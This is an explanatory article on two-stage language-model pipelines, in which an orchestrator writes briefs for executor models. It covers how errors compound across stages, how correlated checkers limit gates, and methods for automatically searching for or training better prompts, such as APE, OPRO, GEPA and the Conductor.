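# Models that write prompts for other models: how two-stage pipelines work, fail and are overseen

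## What a two-stage pipeline is and how it runs

In a two-stage pipeline, one language model (the prompt writer) reads a task and writes instructions, and a second (the executor) carries them out. The two can be different models, or the same model called twice with separate input each time. Some coding assistants and web-research systems run this way for part of their work. The user types one request and receives one answer, and the instructions pass between the models.

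### Prompts and contexts

A language model takes in text and produces text that plausibly continues it. The text that tells it what to do is called a prompt. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) uses translation as an example. A prompt can ask directly for a sentence in French, or it can list a few English sentences with their French translations and leave the last translation blank. Neither prompt requires retraining the model, so the same model can translate text or sort complaints depending on its prompt.

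The context is all the text a model can see during one call or session. Besides the prompt, it usually includes standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the tools the model may use, documents and the conversation so far. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures context in tokens, the word fragments that models process, in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The model itself retains nothing when the call ends. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine several models, describes bare language models as "stateless response generators". Anything a model worked out in one call is missing from the next unless software puts it back into the context.

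A model's output and a prompt are both text, so a program can copy the output of one call directly into the context of another. The second call has no memory of the first, so the copied text is often nearly all the information the executor has. The executor never receives anything the prompt writer inferred about the task but left out.

### Three kinds of text a prompt writer produces

Suppose a mail-order company wants to sort 200 customer complaints by cause, and an employee gives the job to a model.

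The model might write a reusable prompt, an instruction that it writes once, tests on examples and then applies to many inputs. Here it could read, "Give each complaint one of these labels: late delivery, damaged goods, wrong item, billing or other. If a customer names two causes, choose the one that happened first." The company can try this on ten complaints whose causes an employee already knows, fix any errors and then run it on all 200. Researchers have also automated the search for better prompts of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, stores reusable prompts as files. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a user can ask Claude to write such a file, and every later executor of that type starts from it.

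A brief is a narrower instruction that covers one piece of one task, and the system uses it only once. If 40 of the complaints turn out to be about late delivery, the prompt writer might ask a fresh executor to read those 40 and find out whether one courier accounts for most of them. In Claude Code, the brief is the message Claude writes when it delegates work. An executor there can work from both a saved file about how to behave and a brief about what to do now.

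A plan sets out steps and their order, such as sorting, counting, reading the largest group closely and drafting a summary. In one configuration of *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between models, the main model must first call a planner, which returns a "clear, ordered plan" for the main model to follow. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for personal assistants, gives the plan to an ordinary program instead. The first model draws up a graph of which steps depend on which, and a fixed scheduler executes it.

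Errors have different effects in the three cases. A bad rule in a reusable prompt can spoil 200 answers, although a test on ten complaints might expose it first. A bad brief spoils one piece of work, but usually nobody has tested the brief beforehand. A bad plan can produce a useless result even if every step succeeds.

### One run in order

In many current systems, the first model does more than write prompts. An orchestrator is a prompt writer that also collects the executors' answers and decides what happens next. A subagent is an executor that an orchestrator starts, with its own context and often its own tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this design, in which the model decides how to divide the work, from simpler parallel processing, in which a programmer has fixed the division in advance. The guide recommends orchestrators for problems whose subtasks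 nobody can list beforehand.

In the invented complaints example, a run begins when the orchestrator reads the employee's request. The request is ambiguous, because "cause" could mean what the customer blames or which department was at fault. The orchestrator can ask the employee which meaning they intended, or choose one and continue.

Next it splits the complaints into ten batches of 20, since they do not depend on one another. The final summary depends on all ten batches, so it has to come after them.

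The orchestrator then writes the instructions, and systems differ in how much they include. The executor template in *E³-Orch* (2026), a system for training orchestrators, has slots for the overall task, the results of completed milestones, the outputs of earlier steps in the plan and the executor's own subtask. It tells the executor to attempt only that subtask and to return a marked failure with a reason if it cannot finish. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for long web-research questions, requires more of the prompt writer. Each brief explains why the subtask matters, what the investigation has established, what remains uncertain and which directions have already been tried. The paper reports that subagents given only a simple task instruction tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts that the main agent had confirmed. For the complaints, a fuller brief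 would tell the executor on batch seven that a parcel left out in the rain counts as damaged goods, as the orchestrator decided during batch two.

The software now starts the executors. It opens a new context for each one, inserts the instruction and runs the model. If the system allows it, several batches run at once. The new context usually contains more than the instruction. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent starts with its standing prompt, the delegation message and, for most types, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files that Claude has already read. An exception is the fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

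When the executors finish, the orchestrator collects their answers. In SearchSwarm, it receives the subagents' final reports but not the steps that led to them, so Lan and colleagues make subagents attach a source link to every important conclusion. An executor that sorts complaints could similarly return each label with the phrase in the complaint that justified it.

Last, the orchestrator combines the answers or tries again. Two batches might come back with the label "courier problem", which is not on the list. For such cases, *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) provides one command that revises the task of a subagent that is still running and another that starts a new attempt, which can draw on evidence from an abandoned one. A gate is a check between two stages that can stop, correct or send back what passes. Here the gate could be a few lines of ordinary code that reject any label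 outside the agreed five.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, using a language model to grade how well each one split the work, delegated it and combined the results. Combining consistently received the lowest scores. The drop was largest on long survey articles and on tables compiled from web searches, where the orchestrator had to turn partial drafts and findings into one coherent whole. The complaints example makes combining look much easier than it is in these tasks, because it only involves adding up labels.

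### What the prompt writer decides

An executor needs more than an instruction. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent by four parts, Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*), for instruction, context, tools and model. Its orchestrator fills in all four each time it delegates.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented complaints example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The objective and what counts as success | One label from the list of five for every complaint |
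| Context | The information the executor works from | The labels with a sample of each, and 20 complaints |
| Tools | The actions open to the executor | Order lookup, with no power to issue refunds |
| Model | Which model does the work | A small, cheap one |

Ruan and colleagues group instruction and context as the executor's working memory, and tools and model as its capabilities. They object to earlier systems that treated subagents merely as separate contexts, with no specialised abilities, and to others that offered a fixed set of roles that could not cover every subtask.

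Their orchestrator can only delegate, by specifying the four parts, or finish, by giving the final answer. It never accesses files or websites itself. An executor typically returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. Gao and colleagues use a similar framework, in which each subagent has a role, a model, a set of tools and a local context, and the orchestrator may not use tools. Other designs are less strict. In SearchSwarm, the main agent can run its own searches when a question is too shallow to be worth delegating. In Claude Code, a person may have already set the tools and the model in a saved file, so Claude writes only the delegation message.

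### One model in both roles

The four parts don't require the executor to be a different model from the prompt writer. A pipeline is a same-model pair if one model fills both roles in separate contexts, and a mixed pair if two different models fill them. Claude Code produces same-model pairs by default, because a custom subagent uses the main conversation's model unless its file specifies another.

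An early and clear case is the method of Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played a "conductor" and also every "expert" that the conductor consulted. A short program ran the loop:

1. The program puts the user's question into a template with general instructions and sends it to the conductor.
2. It searches the conductor's reply for an instruction to an expert, which the conductor has to enclose in triple quotation marks, or for a marked final answer.
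3. If it finds an instruction, it sends that text to GPT-4 in a new call and adds the expert's answer to the conductor's history.
4. If it finds a final answer, it returns the answer and stops.
5. If it finds neither, it adds an error message to the history.

After step 3 or step 5, the conductor gets another turn with the longer history, up to a set number of rounds. An expert receives only the conductor's instruction and the template around it. Unless the conductor copies them in, the expert's context doesn't include the user's question, the other experts' answers or anything the same "expert" wrote before. The conductor is told in its standing instructions that experts "have no memory" and that it must give them complete information every time.

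Suzgun and Kalai regarded this isolation as a strength and called it "fresh eyes". Language models tend to repeat their own mistakes within a conversation, and a call whose input leaves out the faulty reasoning may be more likely to catch the error. Their example is the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, here 6, 11, 12 and 13. One expert proposed a solution and a second found it wrong. The conductor then sent a request for a program. Another expert fixed an error in the program and ran it, and a mathematics expert checked the output.

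Across eight tasks, GPT-4 averaged 54.8% with a plain prompt and 59.1% with the added line "Let's think step by step". It averaged 61.4% with meta-prompting, and 72.9% when the experts could also run Python code. Adding Python therefore accounted for 11.5 of the 18.1 points gained over the plain prompt. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 scored 3% with the plain prompt, 11% with meta-prompting and 67% with Python added. On naming shapes from their drawing code, it scored ten points higher with the step-by-step line than with meta-prompting and Python.

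The most direct test of fresh eyes is the comparison with multi-persona prompting, where one model plays several characters in a single context. Multi-persona prompting averaged 57.7%, against 61.4% for meta-prompting without Python. But that lead comes from one task, finding checkmate in one move, where multi-persona prompting scored 17.2% and meta-prompting 57.2%. Over the other seven tasks, multi-persona prompting scored slightly higher, at 63.5% against 62.0%. The experiment showed that one model can direct fresh copies of itself, but it is much weaker evidence that separate contexts improve answers in general. Newer models have also long since overtaken the one it tested.

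Suzgun and Kalai also reported that the many calls were expensive, that the experts worked one at a time, and that the conductor sometimes left out information an expert needed. Later systems have removed the one-at-a-time limit, but the risk of omission remains wherever the executor starts with a fresh context. In SearchSwarm, which is also a same-model pair when one model runs the whole system, the subagent works from the brief alone and returns only a report to the main agent. Lan and colleagues therefore prefer to describe their system as one model managing its own context. The model compresses its context into the brief and the subagent's work into the report, choosing what to leave out of each.

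### Where the idea came from

People built the first chains by hand. Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea from crowdsourcing, where requesters split large jobs into small ones for online workers. They linked several calls to one model so that each output fed the next. In their main example, the first call split blunt feedback on a presentation into separate problems, the second suggested remedies for each, and the third wrote a friendly paragraph. Twenty people tried the same model with and without chains, and got better results with the chains about 82% of the time. With chains, they could also read and edit the text between steps, so part of the improvement may have come from their own work.

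In 2022 models began to write the intermediate questions. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model break a problem into easier ones and solve them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. On the hardest split of SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, this raised accuracy from 16.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 99.7%. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, divided the work further. A "decomposer" model wrote a small program one step at a time, and a controller passed each step to a separate handler, which could be another prompted model or ordinary software such as a search engine. One command, "foreach", applied the same question to every item in a list, as in the complaints job. People still wrote the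 worked examples in both methods, and the handlers' prompts in the second. In meta-prompting, GPT-4 also wrote the experts' instructions, working from one general prompt used for every task.

### Why people split the work

Context limits are the reason developers mention most. Every model has a maximum context length, and quality declines before the context is full. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens grows, and attributes it partly to these models relating every token to every other, which makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens. At 300 words each, the 200 invented complaints would total roughly 80,000 tokens, well over half of the 128,000 that Lan and colleagues allow their main agent. A subagent can work through tens of thousands of tokens in its own context and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

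Splitting a task can also save time, since independent pieces can run in parallel, but how much depends on how the orchestrator arranges the work. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Kimi-k2.5 ran the most subagents at once, yet Gemini-3-flash gained the most speed with a moderate number, because waiting and repeated work offset the benefit of running more.

A third motive is specialisation. Qi and colleagues argue that one agent with many duties runs into conflicts between its instructions, its objectives and the space in its context. Separate executors can have different tools and permissions, so a code reviewer, for instance, can be allowed to read files but not change them. The reviewer also starts without the assumptions that built up in the main conversation.

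A two-stage pipeline can also save money, because a strong model can write the sorting instruction once and a cheaper one can apply it 200 times. Ruan and colleagues had a model revise their orchestrator's own instruction based on past successes and costs. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the success rate rose by about three percentage points and the average cost fell by 18.5%.

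Every subagent needs a context, uses tokens and adds a layer between the user and the work. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, from Anthropic, suggests delegating when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces. It advises against subagents for small jobs, simultaneous edits to one file, and sequences in which each step needs the full output of the previous one. Sorting the complaints clearly meets the criteria for delegation, but drafting a single apology letter to all 200 customers would not.

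## What probability theory says about errors in a chain

A two-stage pipeline can fail because the prompt writer misunderstands the task or because the executor gets it wrong despite sound instructions. Elementary probability is enough to work out how these errors combine.

### Two stages

Call a brief faithful if an executor that followed it exactly would do what the user wanted. Let *a* be the probability that the brief is faithful, and *s* the probability that the executor succeeds on a faithful brief. An executor can also succeed on a bad brief, for instance because the instruction plainly doesn't fit the complaints in front of it. Let *r* be the probability of that. A correct answer comes about in one of these two ways and never both, so the probabilities add:

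end-to-end accuracy = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

With *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a pipeline whose two stages each work 90% of the time works 82% of the time.

The formula holds whether or not the two stages fail independently, because *s* and *r* already depend on which kind of brief the executor received. A developer assumes independence when they multiply using a value of *s* from another source, such as a benchmark with human-written instructions.

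Rearranging the formula as *r* + *a*(*s* − *r*) shows that each extra percentage point of faithful briefs raises accuracy by *s* − *r* percentage points, here 0.8. If the executor could also read the user's original request and *r* rose to 0.5, accuracy would reach 0.86 with the same briefs. For an executor that does exactly what it is told, *r* is close to zero, so the pipeline almost never succeeds unless the brief is faithful.

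### Adding a gate

A gate between the stages can catch a share *q* of bad briefs and send each back to the prompt writer for one rewrite. If a brief is bad with probability *e*, and a rewrite is as reliable as a first attempt, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives the share still bad afterwards as *e*(1 − *q*) + *q*·*e*². The first term covers the bad briefs that the gate misses, and the second covers those it catches but the writer gets wrong again. For *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7, the share is 0.037, so *a* rises to 0.963 and end-to-end accuracy to about 0.87. Even a perfect gate could not raise accuracy above 0.9, because the executor still fails on one faithful brief in ten.

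This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the gate also sent back one faithful brief in ten, and the rewrites went wrong at the usual rate, accuracy would be about 0.86. Checkers do raise false alarms in practice. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had one model check another's answers to hard mathematics problems, and a strong checker rejected 46% of the answers when 39% were wrong.

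The assumption about rewrites is also optimistic, because a writer that misread the request once may well misread it again. If half of the rewrites were bad, accuracy would be about 0.85.

### Longer chains

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the success rate at 90.4% for 10 steps and 36.6% for 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the rate falls below one half at step 69. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the familiar version of this argument to LeCun, who applied it in 2023 to the tokens a model writes.

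*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops a more hopeful reading of the same curve. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% brings only a small improvement on a short test, but it increases the length of chain that succeeds half the time from 69 steps to about 690.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, states the product as a bound. *V*₁ is the probability that one agent returns a wrong result, and *V_d* is the probability that a chain of *d* agents does:

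*V_d* ≤ 1 − (1 − *V*₁)^*d*

Maloyan derives the bound for models under attack, but the same algebra applies to ordinary mistakes. It assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that all agents have the same error rate, and that the chain is right whenever every agent is right. If no later agent repairs an earlier mistake, the chain's failure rate equals the bound. For two agents with error rates of 0.1, the bound is 0.19. The pipeline above fails at a rate of 0.18, which is 0.01 lower because the executor sometimes recovers from a bad brief.

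Positive correlation between the stages' errors also usually lowers the true failure rate. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 80 easy and 20 hard. Both stages always succeed on the easy tasks, and each independently succeeds half the time on the hard ones. Each stage is then right on an average of 90 tasks, and multiplying the two success rates predicts 81 correct results. The true expectation is 80 + 20 × 0.25 = 85, because both stages' failures fall on the same 20 tasks, and a task that fails at both stages counts as only one failure. With three or more agents, Maloyan notes, positive correlation between every pair isn't enough to guarantee a lower failure rate. Huseby and Dahl's *Lecture 12*, from a University of Oslo course on system reliability, gives the result under a stronger condition called association, which concerns all the parts jointly.

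Correcting errors can matter even more than whether they are correlated. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented agent whose runs are clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs can't recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

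The bound fails if later steps are less reliable than the *V*₁ measured at the start. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models' accuracy per step doesn't stay constant over a long task, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history made its later steps worse.

### One brief for 200 answers

These formulas give the chance that a single task succeeds. When one instruction governs many tasks, the average success rate stays the same, but the spread of results changes a great deal. In the complaints example, suppose that a sorting rule is wrong with probability 0.1, that a wrong rule makes every answer it governs wrong, and that the executors make no mistakes of their own. The company could use one reusable prompt for everything, a separate brief for each of ten batches, or a separate brief for each complaint.

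| Instructions | Average spoiled | Standard deviation | Chance that none is spoiled | Chance that over half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all 200 | 20 | 60 | 90% | 10% |
| 10, for 20 each | 20 | 19 | 35% | about 0.01% |
| 200, for 1 each | 20 | 4 | almost zero | almost zero |

With a single shared rule, there is a 90% chance that all 200 answers are right and a 10% chance that all are wrong. About 20 answers are wrong every time if the company uses 200 separate briefs instead. A company that needs every label right should prefer the shared rule, and one that can absorb 20 errors but not 200 should prefer separate briefs.

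*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) makes the same point about a single long answer. If ten items are independent and each is right with probability 0.9, there is a 35% chance that all ten are right. In practice, one misread constraint tends to cause errors in everything that depends on it, and one correct step can keep many later items right, so the true chance can be higher or lower than 35%.

Testing the shared rule on ten complaints before using it exposes only some faults. A rule that is wrong for every complaint will fail on the first, but a rule that is wrong for one complaint in ten will still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

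### What a brief can carry

So far a brief has been either faithful or bad. Information theory gives a finer account of what it can lose. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the prompt writer's context, and *M* the brief. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how far knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Since the prompt writer produces *M* from *C* alone, the data-processing inequality applies, as Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out:

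*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Their proof is that a reader of the full context *C* could do whatever an executor can do with the brief *M*, by first writing the same brief and then using it in the same way. So the lowest achievable error rate from *C* is never higher than the lowest from *M*.

Suppose the employee mentioned early in the conversation that "cause" meant the department at fault, and that without this remark the two meanings would be equally likely. The remark carries one bit of information. If the brief only asks for complaints "sorted by cause", it omits that bit, and the executor cannot recover it by reasoning. Each further brief in a chain can lose more information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a new agent with the complete record did as well as one that had kept its memory, and most of the loss came from repeatedly compressing the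 record.

The inequality doesn't cover tool results, because they don't come from *C*. An order lookup can show that a parcel left the warehouse four days late, which the prompt writer may never have known, but it can't show what the employee meant by "cause" unless the tool gives access to the original conversation. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's risk of error into the lowest risk achievable with the information received and the excess from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only the excess, but reading a new source can reduce the minimum.

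A message can also be accurate and carry nothing useful. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely and each agent reports its probability of a match, both correctly report 50% whatever they have seen. Exchanging the connector types would have settled whether the two matched. In a fuller version with capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave all 60.

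Forwarding everything is not always best for a prompt writer, because the inequality compares ideal readers and models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela show that once a single model's effective context has degraded enough, the guarantee in its favour no longer holds, and a good message may preserve more information than the model would have extracted itself. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it answered 22 of 25 lookups correctly. When the agent holding the table received the question first and sent back only the relevant entry, all 25 answers were correct. The model reading the full table also answered all 25 correctly when it was allowed more reasoning.

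### Checkers that share the writer's blind spots

Correlation between the failures of different stages makes a chain more reliable but a check less effective. A chain succeeds only if every stage does, so it succeeds more often when the failures fall on the same tasks. A bad brief gets past a gate only when the writer and the checker both fail, so the gate works better when their failures fall on different tasks. Huseby and Dahl's result covers both cases. Under association, parts that must all work do at least as well as independence predicts, and parts that back each other up do at most as well as it predicts.

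Anchan and Sen put this into the gate formula by replacing *q* with *q*(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the probability that writer and checker share the cause of the failure. If the checker would catch 70% of unrelated errors but shares the cause of half the writer's errors, it catches 35% of them. End-to-end accuracy is then about 0.845, and the gate loses half its benefit. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a checker with a fresh context may have a lower *ρ* than a model rereading its own work.

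Adding more gates of the same kind helps less than it appears to. If each of two gates catches 70% of errors independently, 9% get through both. But if errors pass the first gate because of a misreading that both checkers share, the second may catch none of them. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates an intermediate case in which half of the candidate answers are correct at the start, each gate on its own catches 70% of errors, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The second gate then catches only 49% of the errors that reach it, and the third 38%. After two gates, 86.7% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 91.7% if the gates were independent. After five gates, the figures are 95.3% and 99.8%.

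If checkers of a given kind all fail to detect some of the errors, there is also a limit to how much adding more of them can help. Suppose 90% of briefs are faithful at the start and no checker can detect 30% of the bad ones. By Han's formula, at most 96.8% of the accepted briefs are faithful, however many checkers the company adds. Han's remedy is to change the model family or the source of evidence, for example by checking a label against the order records.

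Decades ago, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested software engineers' hope that separately written versions of a program would fail independently and could outvote one another. According to a University of Washington teaching slide, similar errors often arose in versions written independently from the same specification, so the benefit of using several versions may be additive but not multiplicative. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar fault in language models, which accepted their own wrong answers to medical image questions more readily than other models' wrong answers.

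### Which values need measuring

The practical conclusions depend on the numbers used, and probability theory can't supply them. The 0.9 and 0.7 in these examples are invented. If a single model doing the whole job scored 0.85, it would beat the plain pipeline at 0.82 but lose to the gated one at 0.87. If the checker shared half of the writer's errors, the gated pipeline would also score below the single model, by half a percentage point.

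*q* also depends on the model being checked, so a developer can't look it up as a property of the checker alone. Rajput and colleagues gave one checker school mathematics answers from models of different sizes and found that it accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of a much larger model's. They attribute this to stronger models making subtler mistakes. If the checker accepted bad briefs at the same rates, the same gate would bring the example pipeline to 0.88 with the smallest model as the writer and 0.85 with the larger one.

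Even the success rate depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed around 5%, but the share of replies without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. A program that looks for that line would reject a quarter of the replies, even though a person reading them would see hardly any decline.

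A simple probability model can make useful predictions when its inputs are measured. Anchan and Sen had one language model reconcile ledgers, and measured how its errors grew with context and how much each handoff reduced performance. From these measurements, they predicted that a chain of fresh agents would begin to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover remains untested.

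## Experiments in which models search for or learn to write better prompts

Experiments usually have a program score each prompt by running the executor with it on examples that have known answers and counting how many it gets right. They rarely measure *a*, the probability that a brief is faithful, because someone would have to judge what the user meant. A program can also use the scores to search for a higher-scoring prompt. Most of this research concerns reusable prompts, because a search takes hundreds or thousands of runs and is worthwhile only for a prompt that will be used many times.

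### Automatic Prompt Engineer

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and proposes instructions that could have produced those outputs. A program then runs the target model with each instruction on a small sample of examples. It drops the low-scoring instructions and tests the rest on further samples, so most of the computation goes to promising candidates. Optionally, the model writes variants of the best instructions and the cycle repeats.

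The researchers tested the method on 24 short language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the executor. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24. The average over the middle half of the results was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. APE also did better on every task than an earlier method in which a model wrote an instruction without search or selection. Repeating the cycle added little, because the average candidate improved from round to round but the best one usually stayed the same.

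### OPRO and PE2

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method in which a model writes instructions over several steps. At each step, the model sees its earlier instructions and their scores, ordered from worst to best, and writes eight new ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of 50 instructions written in one go beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test questions, but five steps of eight instructions each produced one that scored 76.3%. The best instruction OPRO found for Google's PaLM 2-L, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the standard phrase "Let's think step by step".

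The results of such a search partly reflect the executor's sensitivity to wording. With the same executor, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, even though it combines two phrases that each scored higher separately. The method also needs a capable model to write the prompts. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites later work in which smaller models had difficulty using long histories.

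In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) thought that earlier methods explained the job too briefly to the model writing the prompts. Their method, PE2, describes the job in detail, specifies where the prompt will appear relative to the input, and has the writer answer set questions about each failed example, such as whether the prompt described the task correctly. With GPT-4 writing prompts for an older OpenAI model, PE2 reached 92.3% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, against 88.5% for each of two earlier methods. Without the set questions, accuracy on validation examples fell from 92% to 87% for the arithmetic problems and from 68% to 61% for GSM8K.

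### GEPA

A score tells the prompt writer that a run failed but not why. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also supplies the record of the run. It works on systems with one or more prompts and leaves the models themselves unchanged:

1. The program divides the training examples into one set for feedback and one for comparing candidates, and scores the starting prompts on the comparison set.
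2. It picks a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
3. It runs the system on a few feedback examples. It records the inputs, reasoning, tool results and outputs, along with the score and any text from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A model reads the current prompt and this record, works out which parts of the prompt contributed to the successes and failures, and writes a replacement.
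5. The program repeats the same examples with the new prompt. If the score has risen, the new candidate joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole comparison set. Otherwise, the program discards it.
6. When the budget of runs is used up, the program returns the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

The selection in step 2 keeps the pool varied. The program keeps any candidate that has the top score on at least one comparison example, unless another candidate does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of these at random, favoring those that lead on more examples. In the complaints job, a sorting rule that was mediocre overall but best at complaints with two causes could be kept, and later rules could build on it. In tests on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this selection method gave an average gain of 12.4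 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The system runs one search, summarises what it finds and writes a second query. The starting prompt for the second query named only the inputs and the output. GEPA's version included instructions to look for what the first search had missed and not to rephrase the question. For instance, if the summary gave the population of one parish and the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

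Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Starting score | After GRPO | After GEPA | Runs in GEPA's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
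| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and by about six points on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs counts only GEPA's runs before the winning prompt appeared, which was 678 on IFBench. The full searches used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO, according to the table's totals, and most of those runs were for scoring candidate prompts. GEPA's advantage also depends on how many runs reinforcement learning is given. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands, and on IFBench the model was slightly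 worse after 24,000 runs of GRPO than before training. The results are good evidence for prompt search when runs are scarce, but they don't show how the two methods would compare if reinforcement learning had more runs.

GEPA also did well against other prompt-search methods. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the executor, it raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and worked examples together, reached 58.7. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B kept much of their benefit when used with GPT-4.1 Mini.

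### Replications and successors in 2026

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with newer models, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write prompts for two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 competition problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 HotpotQA questions it improved neither model's score, as DeepSeek's fell slightly and the search for Qwen returned the one-line prompt it had started with. A carefully hand-written prompt did worse than the one-line prompt with both models.

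This is consistent with the 20-point gain on HotpotQA in the original paper, because Giummarra and colleagues set an easier task. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to find the documents, so a better prompt could improve its searches. Giummarra and colleagues gave the executor ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, and both models already scored above 81% with a one-line instruction, so there was probably little room for a better prompt to raise the scores.

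Two successors to GEPA change the search procedure. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) develops several revisions at once and scores only 20 of them on the full comparison set, compared with GEPA's 30. On seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, at least one of its variants led, though not necessarily the same one each time. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) replaces the fixed loop with an agent that decides what to test and keeps notes on what it has learned.

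### The RL Conductor

Searching for a better brief makes little sense when the pipeline will use it only once, so researchers can instead train the prompt writer to produce a good brief on its first attempt. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI did this in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, starting from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Their model, the Conductor, writes a plan of up to five steps and never answers a question itself. The plan consists of three lists, which give the model for each step, its brief, and whether it may see the earlier briefs and answers. An ordinary program carries out the steps in order and returns the last answer. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one model to devise an efficient algorithm, then asked a second, which could see the first one's answer, to write it in Python.

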